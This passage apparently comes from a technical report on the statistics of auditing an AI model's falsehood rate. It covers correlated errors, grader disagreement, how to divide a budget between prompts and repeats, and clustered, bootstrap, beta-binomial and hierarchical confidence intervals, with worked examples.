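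Errors can become more frequent during a conversation without being correlated. If the risk rose from 3% in the first turn to 6% in the third in every session, which sessions contained errors could still be random. But an audit that used only opening questions would understate the falsehood rate of a system that people use for long conversations.

*ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) measured the correlation more directly. The study gave five models the patients' questions, in order, from 238 conversations between patients and doctors on a Reddit forum, and GPT-4o compared each reply with the doctor's. The next reply was wrong 35% to 44% of the time after a wrong reply, and 6% to 22% of the time after a fully correct one. Combined with each model's overall rate of wrong replies, these results imply a ρ of roughly 0.25 to 0.31 between neighbouring turns. The estimate is approximate because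 the overall rate changes from turn to turn.

That pattern could arise even if no errors carried forward, because some patients have harder problems. To separate the two causes, Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier replies with the doctors' replies. This should have helped if the models' own mistakes were the main problem, but only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly improved, and three of the five models did significantly worse. GPT-5's score in the third turn fell from 59 to 50 out of 100. Munnangi and Savage conclude that harder follow-up questions are the main reason for the decline. But the doctors' replies averaged 62 words, against 227 to 386 for the models, so the swap removed useful context along with the errors.

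*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite result, tracing 70% to 90% of errors in multi-turn conversations to earlier replies. The results probably differ because that study kept only conversations in which the model was right more than 70% of the time when given all the information at once. This excludes most questions that are too hard for the model in any form and leaves those where the conversation itself causes errors.

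Two turns in a session may fail together because the first error led to the second or because both turns concern a rare disease. The cause matters to a developer who wants to fix the problem, but it doesn't change the auditor's interval. The auditor sampled whole sessions from the population of conversations, so the session is the independent unit. If the correlation ρ between errors in any two turns of a session is 0.28, 200 sessions of three turns contain 600 answers but estimate the error rate only about as precisely as 385 independent answers.

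The auditor also needs to group sessions that share an opening prompt. Ten runs of the same opening question may develop into ten different conversations, but they all start with the same subject and the same gaps in the model's knowledge. If the system remembers earlier conversations, the auditor should use a fresh account for each session or treat all sessions from one account as a single cluster.

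### Verdicts from one automated grader

An automated grader is itself a language model, and its mistakes recur for the same reasons. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* had seven models each judge ten times whether a response agreed with a reference answer. The correlation between verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts carried less information than two independent ones. The study calculated this correlation separately for correct and incorrect responses, because otherwise even a perfect grader would have shown a high correlation by accepting the correct responses and rejecting the rest.

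A standard statistical method for estimating a grader's error rates assumes that repeated verdicts are independent given whether the response is correct. On these data, its 95% intervals for how often a grader accepts an incorrect response missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings. Unanimous verdicts pushed its estimates of the graders' error rates close to zero.

In Yagubyan's experiment, an average of 13.6% of a grader's verdicts disagreed with its own majority verdict over 50 trials. About 30% of questions had no such disagreement, while another 28% had disagreement rates above 20%. The grader had to choose the better of two answers that were deliberately close in quality, which is harder than checking a date, so a truthfulness grader may well be more consistent. Repeating the verdict helps with items the grader judges inconsistently, but not with those it gets wrong every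 time.

A grader can also be too strict or too lenient across the whole audit. Zhu and colleagues had five models grade each other's answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B received an average of 8.0 out of 10 from itself and 6.0 from Claude Sonnet 4.6. With one grader and one answer per question, differences between graders made up more than 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score. Adding questions or repeats reduces the other sources of variance but not this one, because all 2,000 answers in an audit with one grader share that grader's strictness or leniency and so form a single cluster in this respect.

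Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating several graders through the answers, which costs no more than using one. This averages out the differences between graders, but not the errors they share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found many shared errors among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected number of less than one if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

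Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the 9.6% overlap between Qwen and Llama. A grader choosing among three labels can be wrong in only two ways, while a trivia question has countless wrong answers. People also disagreed on many of Kohli's items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. True/false grading is closer to the three-label task, which is a reason to expect a panel's mistakes to coincide.

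Shared mistakes damage an audit most when graders accept the same plausible falsehood, because the measured falsehood rate is then too low and the graders' agreement makes it look well supported. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel of graders working without reference answers is likely to miss the same false claims, and sends the riskiest accepted answers to be checked against sources.

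## How many prompts and how many repeats to use

An auditor who wants to estimate a falsehood rate should usually draw many prompts and collect only a few answers to each. Collecting more than one answer per prompt saves money when a new prompt costs much more than another answer to an existing one.

### Two sources of variance

A second audit of the same system would give a somewhat different rate for two reasons: it would use other prompts, and the model would answer partly at random. With N prompts and K answers to each,

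variance of the falsehood rate = (B + W/K)/N.

Here B is the variance of the error rates pᵢ from prompt to prompt, and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance between repeated answers to one prompt. More answers per prompt reduce only the W term, while more prompts reduce both. Since ρ is B's share of the total variance p(1 − p), an equivalent formula is

variance of the falsehood rate = [p(1 − p)/N] × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

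The second bracket is 1 when the auditor takes one answer per prompt (K = 1), and it falls towards ρ as K grows. Repeats of one prompt therefore never give more information than 1/ρ independent answers.

In the earlier example, where 14 of 200 prompts produced all the false answers, B was 0.0234, W was 0.015 and ρ was 0.61, so the limit is 1.6. One answer to each of the 200 prompts gives a margin of error of ±2.7 percentage points. Ten answers to each give ±2.2, and unlimited answers would give ±2.1. If the auditor instead spread 2,000 answers over 2,000 different prompts, the margin would be ±0.9.

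Miller gives an example with more randomness, in which error rates range evenly from 0 to 100%. Then B is 1/12, W is 1/6 and ρ is 1/3. Using K answers per prompt instead of one multiplies the variance by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two answers cut it by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Few audits would look like this, because the falsehood rate would be 50%. If errors recur on a few weak prompts, ρ is higher and repeats help less.

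For multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single token, the auditor can eliminate W by reading off the probability of a wrong answer instead of sampling. Setting the temperature to 0 also removes most of W, but Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. Suppose the prompts in the last example are true/false questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is wrong every time on the questions it used to get wrong more than half the time, and right every time on the rest. B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance with one answer per prompt stays the same, but repeats can no longer reduce it. The falsehood rate may also change. If error rates range evenly from 0 to two thirds, it is 33% with sampling and 25% at temperature 0.

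### The cheapest combination

Each prompt has a cost of its own, c₁, because somebody has to write or select it and check a reference answer. Each answer costs c₂ to generate and grade. The audit therefore costs N(c₁ + Kc₂). For a given precision, N must be proportional to ρ + (1 − ρ)/K, so the total cost is proportional to

[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K] × (c₁ + Kc₂) = ρc₁ + (1 − ρ)c₂ + ρc₂K + (1 − ρ)c₁/K.

Only the last two terms depend on K. One grows with K and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

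K = √[(c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

Survey statisticians have long used this formula. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, apply it to surveys in developing countries, where interviewers visit a sample of small areas and question several women in each. The average ρ across the survey questions was 0.06. At that value, if adding an area costs 20 times as much as adding an interview, the optimum is about 18 interviews per area. For an audit with the same cost ratio and a ρ of 0.61, the formula gives 3.6 answers per prompt.

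For a margin of error e at 95% confidence, the auditor then needs

N = (1.96/e)² × p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

prompts. Suppose the auditor expects a falsehood rate of 4% and wants a margin of ±1 point, and that a prompt costs 20 and a graded answer 1. With the unrounded ρ of 0.609, the options are:

| Answers per prompt | Prompts | Graded answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,476 | 1,476 | 30,996 |
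| 2 | 1,188 | 2,376 | 26,136 |
| 4 | 1,043 | 4,172 | 25,032 |
| 10 | 957 | 9,570 | 28,710 |
| 20 | 928 | 18,560 | 37,120 |

For the same margin of error, an audit with four answers per prompt costs 19% less than an audit with one, and three or five answers would cost almost the same as four. Going from four to ten saves 86 prompts but adds about 5,400 answers. If the budget is fixed instead, the number of prompts is the budget divided by c₁ + Kc₂, the cost of one prompt with K answers. A budget of 20,000 would pay for 833 prompts with four answers each and give a margin of ±1.1 points.

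A second answer per prompt saves money only if c₁/c₂ is more than 2ρ/(1 − ρ), which is about 3 in this example. When experts grade the answers by hand, an answer may cost nearly as much as a prompt, in which case one answer per prompt is best. If several prompts depend on the same fact, the auditor needs more prompts than the formula gives.

With a margin of ±1 point, a system that deserves to pass can still have only about a 50% chance of passing. Suppose its true rate is 4%, the limit is 5%, and it passes only if the whole interval is below the limit. About half of all audits will measure a rate above 4%, and their intervals will extend past 5%. To give the system an 80% chance of passing, the auditor replaces 1.96 in the formula with 1.96 + 0.84, where 0.84 is the 80th percentile of the standard normal distribution. This roughly doubles the number of prompts, from 1,043 to 2,131. Miller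 makes the same adjustment when planning comparisons between models.

### How large the two parts are in practice

In the coding test of *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, the median ρ was 0.74. Unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model with the lowest ρ.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) seems to find the opposite, but it reports on the difference in score between two models that answer the same questions. Random answering usually contributed more noise to that difference than the choice of questions did. Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the variation between questions cancels in the subtraction, while the random variation of both models remains. On the mathematics test MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from random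 answering. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on software tasks, the ratio was about a sixth. An audit of one system has no second score to subtract, so the variation between questions does not cancel.

The split also depended on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise in paired comparisons came from the choice of questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from random answering at 0.8, while the total noise stayed about the same. This fits Miller's warning that a lower temperature may only move variance from random answering to the choice of questions.

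For a single model, Wang's data suggest a more even split. The success rates on individual questions roughly follow a beta distribution whose two parameters add up to 1, which implies a ρ of 0.5. The sum tended to be smaller for more accurate models, so their ρ would be higher. Wang fitted the distribution to pooled answers from models of similar accuracy, which probably evens out some differences between questions. If so, the ρ of any one model would be higher than the fit implies.

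In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested how the error of an estimate depends on the way a fixed number of model calls is divided. The experiment compared three plans on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with known answers. In the first, each question was asked three times. In the second, more questions were asked once each. The third used a pilot to choose among new questions, other wordings and repeats.

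The plan with three repeats had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the pilot-based plan. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the pilot-based plan added new questions until none were left, then added other wordings of the same questions. At large budgets, its error was about half that of the plan that used each question once, whose error stopped falling when the questions ran out.

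Messing counted only calls, as if new questions cost nothing. Under the cost formula, repeats aren't worthwhile in that case either, since K falls to its minimum of one answer when c₁ is 0. However, repeats alone can't explain a ratio as high as 2.4. With three answers per prompt, the design effect is at most 3, so the error is at most 1.73 times as large as with the same number of answers to different prompts. The larger ratios probably arose because the pool had only about 200 questions. Covering nearly all of a pool leaves little uncertainty about the score on that pool, but an auditor can never cover all the prompts that users might type.

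### Estimating ρ in a pilot

The auditor needs rough values of p and ρ before choosing N and K, and may be able to get them from an earlier audit of a similar system with similar prompts. Aliaga and Ren calculate ρ from the design effect of an earlier survey, using ρ = (design effect − 1)/(m − 1).

Without an earlier audit, the auditor can estimate ρ from a pilot with two answers per prompt. Two answers to prompt i get different verdicts with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so W is half the share of prompts whose verdicts differ, and the general estimator for ρ is approximately 1 − W/[p(1 − p)]. If 4% of answers are false and the verdicts differ on 3% of prompts, W is 0.015 and ρ is about 0.61.

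In a pilot, having many prompts matters more than having many repeats. With 100 prompts, the auditor would expect three disagreements but could easily see one or six. At a rate of 4%, one disagreement would give an estimate of 0.87 for ρ, and six would give 0.22. With 300 prompts, the auditor would usually see 6 to 12 disagreements, and the estimate would fall between 0.48 and 0.74.

The pilot can also be part of the main audit. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a plan with 1,100 runs on 880 coding tasks, in which every task gets one run and a random 220 get a second. They choose those 220 before seeing any results. An auditor who instead repeated only the prompts with false answers would see too many disagreements and underestimate ρ.

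Medical researchers sometimes re-estimate the sample size partway through a trial in the same way. According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, a review of trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment, nobody has established how early the estimate of ρ is stable enough for this. An auditor who plans to enlarge the sample should set the rule for doing so in advance, because checking the interval repeatedly and stopping as soon as it is below the limit would give an unreliable system several chances to pass.

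A wrong guess for ρ leads to a K that is only slightly less efficient. If the auditor guesses 0.3 when the true value is 0.61, the formula gives seven answers per prompt instead of four. Reaching a margin of ±1 point with seven answers would take 982 prompts and cost about 26,500, which is 6% more than the best plan. In the coding study, five runs per problem would widen the interval by 1.3% if problems cost ten times as much as assumed, and by 9% if they cost a tenth as much.

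The same guess does more harm to the choice of N. With a ρ of 0.3 and seven answers per prompt, the auditor would calculate that 591 prompts are enough, but the margin would actually be ±1.3 points. It is safer to calculate N with a ρ near the top of the plausible range, such as 0.74, which gives 1,188 prompts with four answers each. One answer to each of 1,476 prompts gives the planned margin whatever ρ is, provided the guess for the falsehood rate is right. If the rate is 6% instead of 4%, every plan needs about 47% more prompts.

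### When extra repeats are worth buying

Sometimes the prompts in the audit are the only ones that matter. For example, a health regulator might have a list of 300 questions about vaccines that every system must answer. Differences between prompts then add no uncertainty, because the auditor has tested every prompt on the list. The variance is W/(NK), and more repeats can bring it as close to zero as the auditor wants.

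Cheng and colleagues designed their plan for a fixed set like this. If every task gives the same result on every run, one run per task gives the exact score, but the evaluator can't know that without repeating some tasks. They tested the plan on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding test. In 15 of 16 model configurations, the plan's intervals were narrower on average than those from picking runs at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. These intervals cover only the score on the chosen tasks, so they would be too narrow for a certificate about a wider population of prompts.

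Repeats are also necessary to find prompts that fail only sometimes. If a prompt has an error rate of q, the chance of at least one false answer in K answers is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. For a prompt that fails one time in ten, this is 34% with four answers and 65% with ten, and it takes 29 answers to reach 95%. In a case study for *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), estimates of a model's behaviour on a question settled after about 20 samples, and the study used 30 to be safe. Few auditors could collect 30 answers for each of a thousand prompts, but they could do it for a small set where a single false answer might be dangerous, such as questions about drug doses.

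An auditor can also vary the number of repeats from prompt to prompt. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, describes a two-step method. The auditor first collects the same small number of answers to every prompt, then divides the rest of the budget among prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of their first results. But if the first round of a truthfulness audit collects three answers per prompt, a prompt with a 10% error rate will produce three true answers 73% of the time. Its standard deviation would then be zero, so it would get no more answers. To catch such prompts, the auditor needs a larger first round or a minimum number of extra answers for every prompt.

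*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling when an estimate is precise enough or has stopped improving. In nine tests with about 200 items and ten planned runs per item, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the runs. Stopping early would have changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points and at most 2.2, which is small for most purposes but not when the measured rate is one point from the limit.

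The software applies extra caution when the measured rate is below 1%, because a rare event may not have happened yet. It does this only for low rates, so an auditor should score false answers as 1 and true ones as 0. With the opposite scoring, a system with a falsehood rate of 0.5% would have a measured rate of 99.5%, and the software would apply no extra caution.

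## Computing a confidence interval from grouped answers

The same 2,000 graded answers can give very different 95% intervals. The right interval depends on which prompts the falsehood rate is meant to describe and on how the auditor chose the prompts.

### The prompts in the audit or the prompts users type

In its February 2026 publication on statistical models for evaluation, NIST calls accuracy on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". A falsehood rate has the same two versions.

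In the audit of 200 prompts with ten answers each, 14 prompts produced all 80 false answers. If the rate describes only those 200 prompts, its variance is W/(NK), the part due to random answering. W is 0.015, so the standard error is 0.27 percentage points and the interval runs from 3.5% to 4.5%. If the rate describes the population the prompts came from, the variance also includes B/N, the part due to the choice of prompts, and the interval runs from 1.8% to 6.2%.

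Pooling the 2,000 answers as if they were independent gives an interval of 3.1% to 4.9%, which is wrong for both targets. The pooled variance, (B + W)/(NK), is too large for the fixed set, where B doesn't matter, and too small for the population, where extra repeats can't reduce B's contribution.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, illustrates the difference with results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for accuracy on the benchmark, and some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population of questions. A certificate should report the wider interval if users will rely on it to know what to expect.

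The unit of a rate can be as unclear as its population. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines a figure that Anthropic published for Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and for 4 prompts at least one response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But a user receives a single response, and readers can't calculate the rate per response because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

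### The clustered standard error

The standard tool for grouped answers is the clustered standard error, also known as cluster-robust. Let F_c be the number of false answers in cluster c, m_c the number of answers in it, p̂ the overall falsehood rate and n the total number of answers. Miller's formula can then be written as

standard error = √[Σ (F_c − m_c p̂)²] / n,

where the sum runs over all clusters. For each cluster, the auditor subtracts the number of false answers expected at the overall rate from the number observed, and squares the result. Adding up a cluster's answers before squaring brings in the covariances between them, so the auditor never has to estimate ρ.

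In the example, each prompt should produce 0.4 false answers at the overall rate of 4%. The contributions to the sum are:

| Prompts | False answers per prompt | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 186 | 0 | 29.8 |
| 12 | 2 to 8 | 283.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 184.3 |
| Total | | 498.0 |

The standard error is √498/2,000, or 1.12 percentage points, about two and a half times the pooled figure of 0.44.

When every prompt has the same number of answers, the auditor can calculate the standard error more simply. The auditor works out the share of false answers for each prompt, then divides the standard deviation s of those 200 shares by √200. Here s² is 0.0250, which again gives 1.12 points. Miller recommends this calculation for repeated answers.

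If the limit is 5%, whether the system passes depends on the formula. It appears to pass with the pooled interval, which ends at 4.9%, but fails with the clustered interval, which ends at 6.2%. It also fails a one-sided clustered test, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper end, because the 95% upper bound is 5.8%.

Miller measured the size of this correction on three real tests with Anthropic models:

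| Test | What a cluster contains | Pooled standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One question in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The square of each ratio is the design effect. Combined with the average cluster sizes (about 16, 10 and 3 questions), the ratios imply a ρ of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. DROP and RACE-H both test reading comprehension but have very different values of ρ, so an auditor can't guess ρ from the type of test. The MGSM figure suggests that translations of a question provide much more information than repeats of it, at least in school mathematics.

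When clusters are large, even a weak correlation within them can greatly increase the standard error. *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) describes a study of the earnings of 18,946 people in 49 US states. The correlation within states was only 0.032, but with an average of 387 people per state, the correct standard error was 3.7 times the default one.

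Clusters of uneven size increase the variance more than even clusters with the same mean size. If cluster sizes have mean m and variance V, the design effect is about 1 + ρ(m − 1 + V/m). For example, if ρ is 0.3 and the auditor has five questions about each drug, the design effect is 2.2. If half the drugs have one question and the other half have nine, the mean is still five but the design effect is about 3.2. The clustered standard error accounts for this automatically, but the short formula based on average cluster size does not.

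### How the sampling decides the grouping

Answers can share a prompt, a fact, a topic and a language at once, and the formula gives a different result for each grouping. Cameron and Miller report a consensus among economists in favour of larger clusters, as long as there are enough of them. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, dispute this, arguing that the right grouping depends on how the researcher drew the sample and that correlations in the data aren't enough to identify it.

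Two hypothetical audits each contain 200 prompts about 50 drugs. In the first, the auditor picks 50 drugs at random from a list of thousands and writes four prompts about each. Another draw would have included other drugs, so the auditor has to group the answers by drug. In the second, the auditor draws 200 prompts at random from a log of user questions that happens to cover only 50 drugs. Each prompt is an independent draw from the log, even if the model's errors are concentrated in a few drugs. Grouping by drug in this audit would be a mistake, because with a ρ of 0.3 it would make the interval about 1.5 times too wide.

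Abadie and colleagues simulated a population of ten million in 100 groups, drew about 100,000 units at random, and estimated the average effect of a treatment that helped in half the groups and did harm in the other half. The ordinary standard error was 0.004, and about 95% of the intervals based on it contained the true value, as they should. The clustered standard error was 0.100, so anyone comparing the two would have wrongly concluded that clustering was essential.

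Grouping answers by the outermost level is right when the auditor sampled at that level. Repeated answers to the same prompt always belong in the same group, because the auditor sampled that prompt only once.

The formula also assumes that the sampled clusters are a small fraction of the clusters in the population. If a certificate covers exactly 50 drugs and the audit includes all of them, differences between drugs add no uncertainty. The auditor can compute a variance for each drug and combine the variances, weighting each drug by its share of the population.

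Some groupings cross instead of nesting. Suppose an auditor samples 50 drugs and 40 question templates, such as "Can I take X with alcohol?", and combines them. Two prompts may then share a drug, a template or neither. The usual solution is to compute three clustered variances:

variance = V(drug) + V(template) − V(drug and template).

The last term groups only answers that share both clusters, and is subtracted because the other two terms count them twice. If the three standard errors are 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1 points, the combined standard error is √(1.69 + 1.44 − 1.21), or about 1.4 points. Both groupings need plenty of clusters. In small samples, the subtraction can produce a negative variance.

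### Resampling whole prompts

The cluster bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the 200 in the audit, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all ten answers to each drawn prompt and calculate the falsehood rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated rates.

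In the example, this gives about 2.0% to 6.3%. The interval extends further above 4% than below it, which makes sense for a rate that can't go below zero. The method assumes that prompts are independent draws and that the 200 prompts adequately represent the population, but it assumes nothing about how errors are distributed within a prompt. Resampling can't reveal a rare weakness in the model that none of the 200 prompts touched.

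The free Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) has one function that computes a confidence interval by resampling whole clusters. The library's other intervals for true/false results assume independent items, so an auditor who uses one of those will get the pooled interval.

A variant, the hierarchical bootstrap, also redraws the answers within each chosen prompt. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, compared it with the cluster bootstrap on simulated texts by several people, where each person corresponds to a prompt. The average success rate was 90% and ρ was about 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, 95% intervals from the cluster bootstrap contained the true rate 91.7% of the time, and those from the hierarchical bootstrap 94.7%. With about three texts each, the hierarchical intervals were wider than necessary. Before resampling, both versions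 added an imaginary person with one success and one failure, a small correction that Anglin proposes for rates near 0 or 1.

### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model can give an interval for the falsehood rate as well as an estimate of ρ. It assumes that the prompts' error rates follow a beta distribution.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give a simple way to fit the model. (CLT is the central limit theorem, the reason that averages of many independent results roughly follow a normal distribution.) The two unknowns are the overall rate θ and a number d that controls how alike the prompts are, with ρ = 1/(d + 1). The computer draws thousands of pairs of θ and d from a prior, which is a distribution describing what the auditor considers plausible before seeing the data. It weights each pair by the probability of the observed counts under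 that pair. It then resamples the pairs in proportion to their weights, and the middle 95% of the resulting θ values form the interval.

For the 200 prompts, this method gives an interval of roughly 2% to 6.5%. However, the best-fitting beta-binomial has a falsehood rate of about 3.5%, although 4% of the answers were false. It also predicts about three prompts with exactly one false answer, but the data contain none, because most of the uncertain prompts produced false answers about half the time. An auditor should compare the fitted counts with the observed counts before trusting the interval.

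The prior also needs care. Bowyer and colleagues treat all values of θ between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Their prior for d implies a median ρ of 0.59 and only a 5% chance that ρ is below 0.25. Those values are reasonable for repeats of a prompt but much too high for loosely related questions. With 200 prompts the data mostly outweigh the prior, but with ten they may not.

### Mixed and hierarchical models

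A mixed model handles several kinds of grouping at once. It works with the logit of an error rate, ln[p/(1 − p)], which can take any value from minus to plus infinity. For prompt i about topic t,

logit(error rate) = μ + topic effect u_t + prompt effect v_i,

and the model assumes that the topic effects follow one normal distribution and the prompt effects another. The software estimates μ and the spread of each distribution. Adding further terms for wordings or templates is straightforward, including ones that cross.

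To get the falsehood rate from such a model, the auditor must average over the distributions of u and v. Converting μ back to a percentage gives the falsehood rate for a typical prompt, which can be far lower than the average. If μ is −6 and the effects have a combined standard deviation of 3, the rate is 0.25% for a typical prompt but a little above 4% on average over all prompts, because a minority of prompts produce most of the false answers.

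NIST tested generalized linear mixed models, the family this model belongs to, on results from 22 AI models and three benchmarks. The mixed models' estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The intervals are narrower because the method makes more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data. An audit of one system has far less data, so the gain in precision will probably be smaller and the check on the assumptions weaker.

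The statistical models also show where the variation comes from. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of AI models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the AI models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On a task about logical fallacies, the questions differed less, but the AI models were more erratic on each one. An audit would therefore benefit more from adding prompts on the tables task and from repeating prompts on the fallacies task.

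Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a Bayesian version from the UK AI Security Institute. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are repeats, items, subdomains and domains, and it partially pools information between groups. If an audit has 100 prompts about medicine and only eight about tax, the estimate for tax moves some way towards the overall rate, because eight prompts provide little information on their own. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach for evaluations with fewer than 20 results. Fitting the model takes more work than applying a formula, because the software explores parameter values with several random chains and the auditor has to confirm that the chains agree before using the result.

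An example from Luettgau and colleagues shows why the auditor must also choose the population. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly, for a pooled average of about 78%. The hierarchical model put overall performance at about 66%, halfway between the two domains, because it treats them as two examples of a wider class of domains. Luettgau and colleagues consider the pooled figure an overestimate. It is one if both domains matter equally, but if users ask five reasoning questions for every coding question, about 78% of the answers they get will be correct. A truthfulness audit should weight the hierarchical model's estimate for each topic by that topic's share of the stated population of prompts.

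The priors in that example would also suit an audit poorly. They centre overall performance on 50%, so a falsehood rate of 4% would lie almost three standard deviations from the centre. This hardly matters with plenty of data, but small audits are the main reason to use the method. Luettgau and colleagues advise simulating data from the prior before the analysis, which would reveal the problem.

They also criticise averaging repeats first, because it discards the variation between them. This does no harm for a single overall rate with equal numbers of repeats. The 200 prompt averages already vary partly because of random answering, so their standard deviation includes it. Averaging first is a problem only when the auditor wants to know how much of the variation comes from random answering and how much from differences between prompts.

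Cameron and Miller explain that modelling the correlation gives a more precise answer if the model is right, whereas the clustered standard error needs no such model but does need many clusters. For a certificate based on a few hundred prompts, the clustered interval is easier to defend because a developer and an auditor have less to dispute. A mixed model is more useful for estimating rates by topic.

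### Few clusters, or few with errors

The clustered standard error tends to be too small when there are few clusters. An average over so few terms is a poor estimate of the variance, and a sample can by chance miss the clusters that contain the errors. Cameron and Miller say that "few" can mean fewer than 20 or fewer than 50, depending on the data, even when clusters are equal in size.

With G clusters, the auditor can correct the interval by multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1) and replacing 1.96 with the corresponding value from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. That value is 2.02 for 40 clusters, 2.26 for ten and 2.78 for five.

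No number of clusters is enough in every case. MacKinnon (2025), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, writes that researchers can't know when they have enough, because other features of the sample matter too. Cameron and Miller (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that the "few clusters" problem can occur even with many clusters.

Rare errors can cause this. The example has 200 clusters, but 14 of them account for 94% of the sum in the standard error, and the two prompts that always failed account for 37%. If the auditor had drawn a prompt that never failed in place of one of those two, the measured rate would have been 3.5% and the interval 1.5% to 5.5%, which lowers the upper end by 0.7 points.

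Bowyer and colleagues measured how often intervals miss the true rate in small samples, using thousands of artificial data sets with known success rates and 3 to 100 questions each. Even with 100 independent questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. With clustered questions, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave the right coverage in small samples, and bootstrap intervals also did poorly. Among the methods they compared, only the Bayesian beta-binomial model worked at every sample size.

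This comparison somewhat favours their method, because the artificial data came from the same distributions that the method uses as its prior. In further tests with mismatched success rates, its coverage was generally no worse than the standard methods' and often better. The case for caution with small samples is strong, but real prompts can depart from a beta distribution in ways those tests don't cover.

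### The dispute over effective sample size

For independent answers, the Wilson and exact binomial intervals are better than the textbook one. The Wilson interval moves the centre slightly towards 50%, which makes it wider on the side where a small sample is most likely to mislead. The exact binomial interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, includes every rate that could plausibly have produced the observed count, and it guarantees at least 95% coverage. Both take a number of independent answers as input, so an auditor with grouped answers needs to know whether the effective sample size can be used instead.

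Survey statisticians do this, following a 1998 paper by Edward Korn and Barry Graubard. Anglin sets out a version of their calculation. If v is the clustered variance of the rate, the effective sample size is

n* = [p̂(1 − p̂)/v] × (z/t)²,

where z is 1.96 and t is the value from the t distribution for the number of clusters, less one. In the example, the first part is 307 and the correction for the number of clusters brings it to 303. The Wilson interval is then

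[n*p̂ + z²/2 ± z√(n*p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)] / (n* + z²),

or 2.3% to 6.8%. Entering n* and n*p̂, which is 12.1 false answers, in the exact binomial formula gives 2.1% to 6.9%.

Kaur rejects the exact version because the exact interval is defined for whole-number counts from independent trials, and 12.1 false answers out of 303 is not such a count. Matching the variance of the clustered data also doesn't reproduce its full distribution, so 95% coverage is no longer guaranteed. In a proposed reporting template, Kaur asks for the exact interval on the actual counts and a separate interval that models the clustering, using either a beta-binomial model or generalized estimating equations.

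The objection to the word "exact" is correct, but software can handle fractions because it computes the interval from beta distributions, which accept them. Coverage matters more, and in Anglin's simulations the effective sample size worked well in the Agresti-Coull interval, which is closely related to Wilson's. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, coverage was 93.0% without the correction for the number of clusters and 94.7% with it. Anglin didn't test the exact interval on grouped data, but it is usually more conservative than the Agresti-Coull interval, so its coverage should be no worse if the estimate of v is good.

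Kaur's alternatives also have weaknesses. For a single rate with equal clusters, the usual interval from generalized estimating equations is essentially the one based on the clustered standard error, and it has the same problem with few clusters. The exact interval on the actual counts, 80 false answers in 2,000, is 3.2% to 4.95%, so a reader who saw only that interval would conclude that the system had passed.

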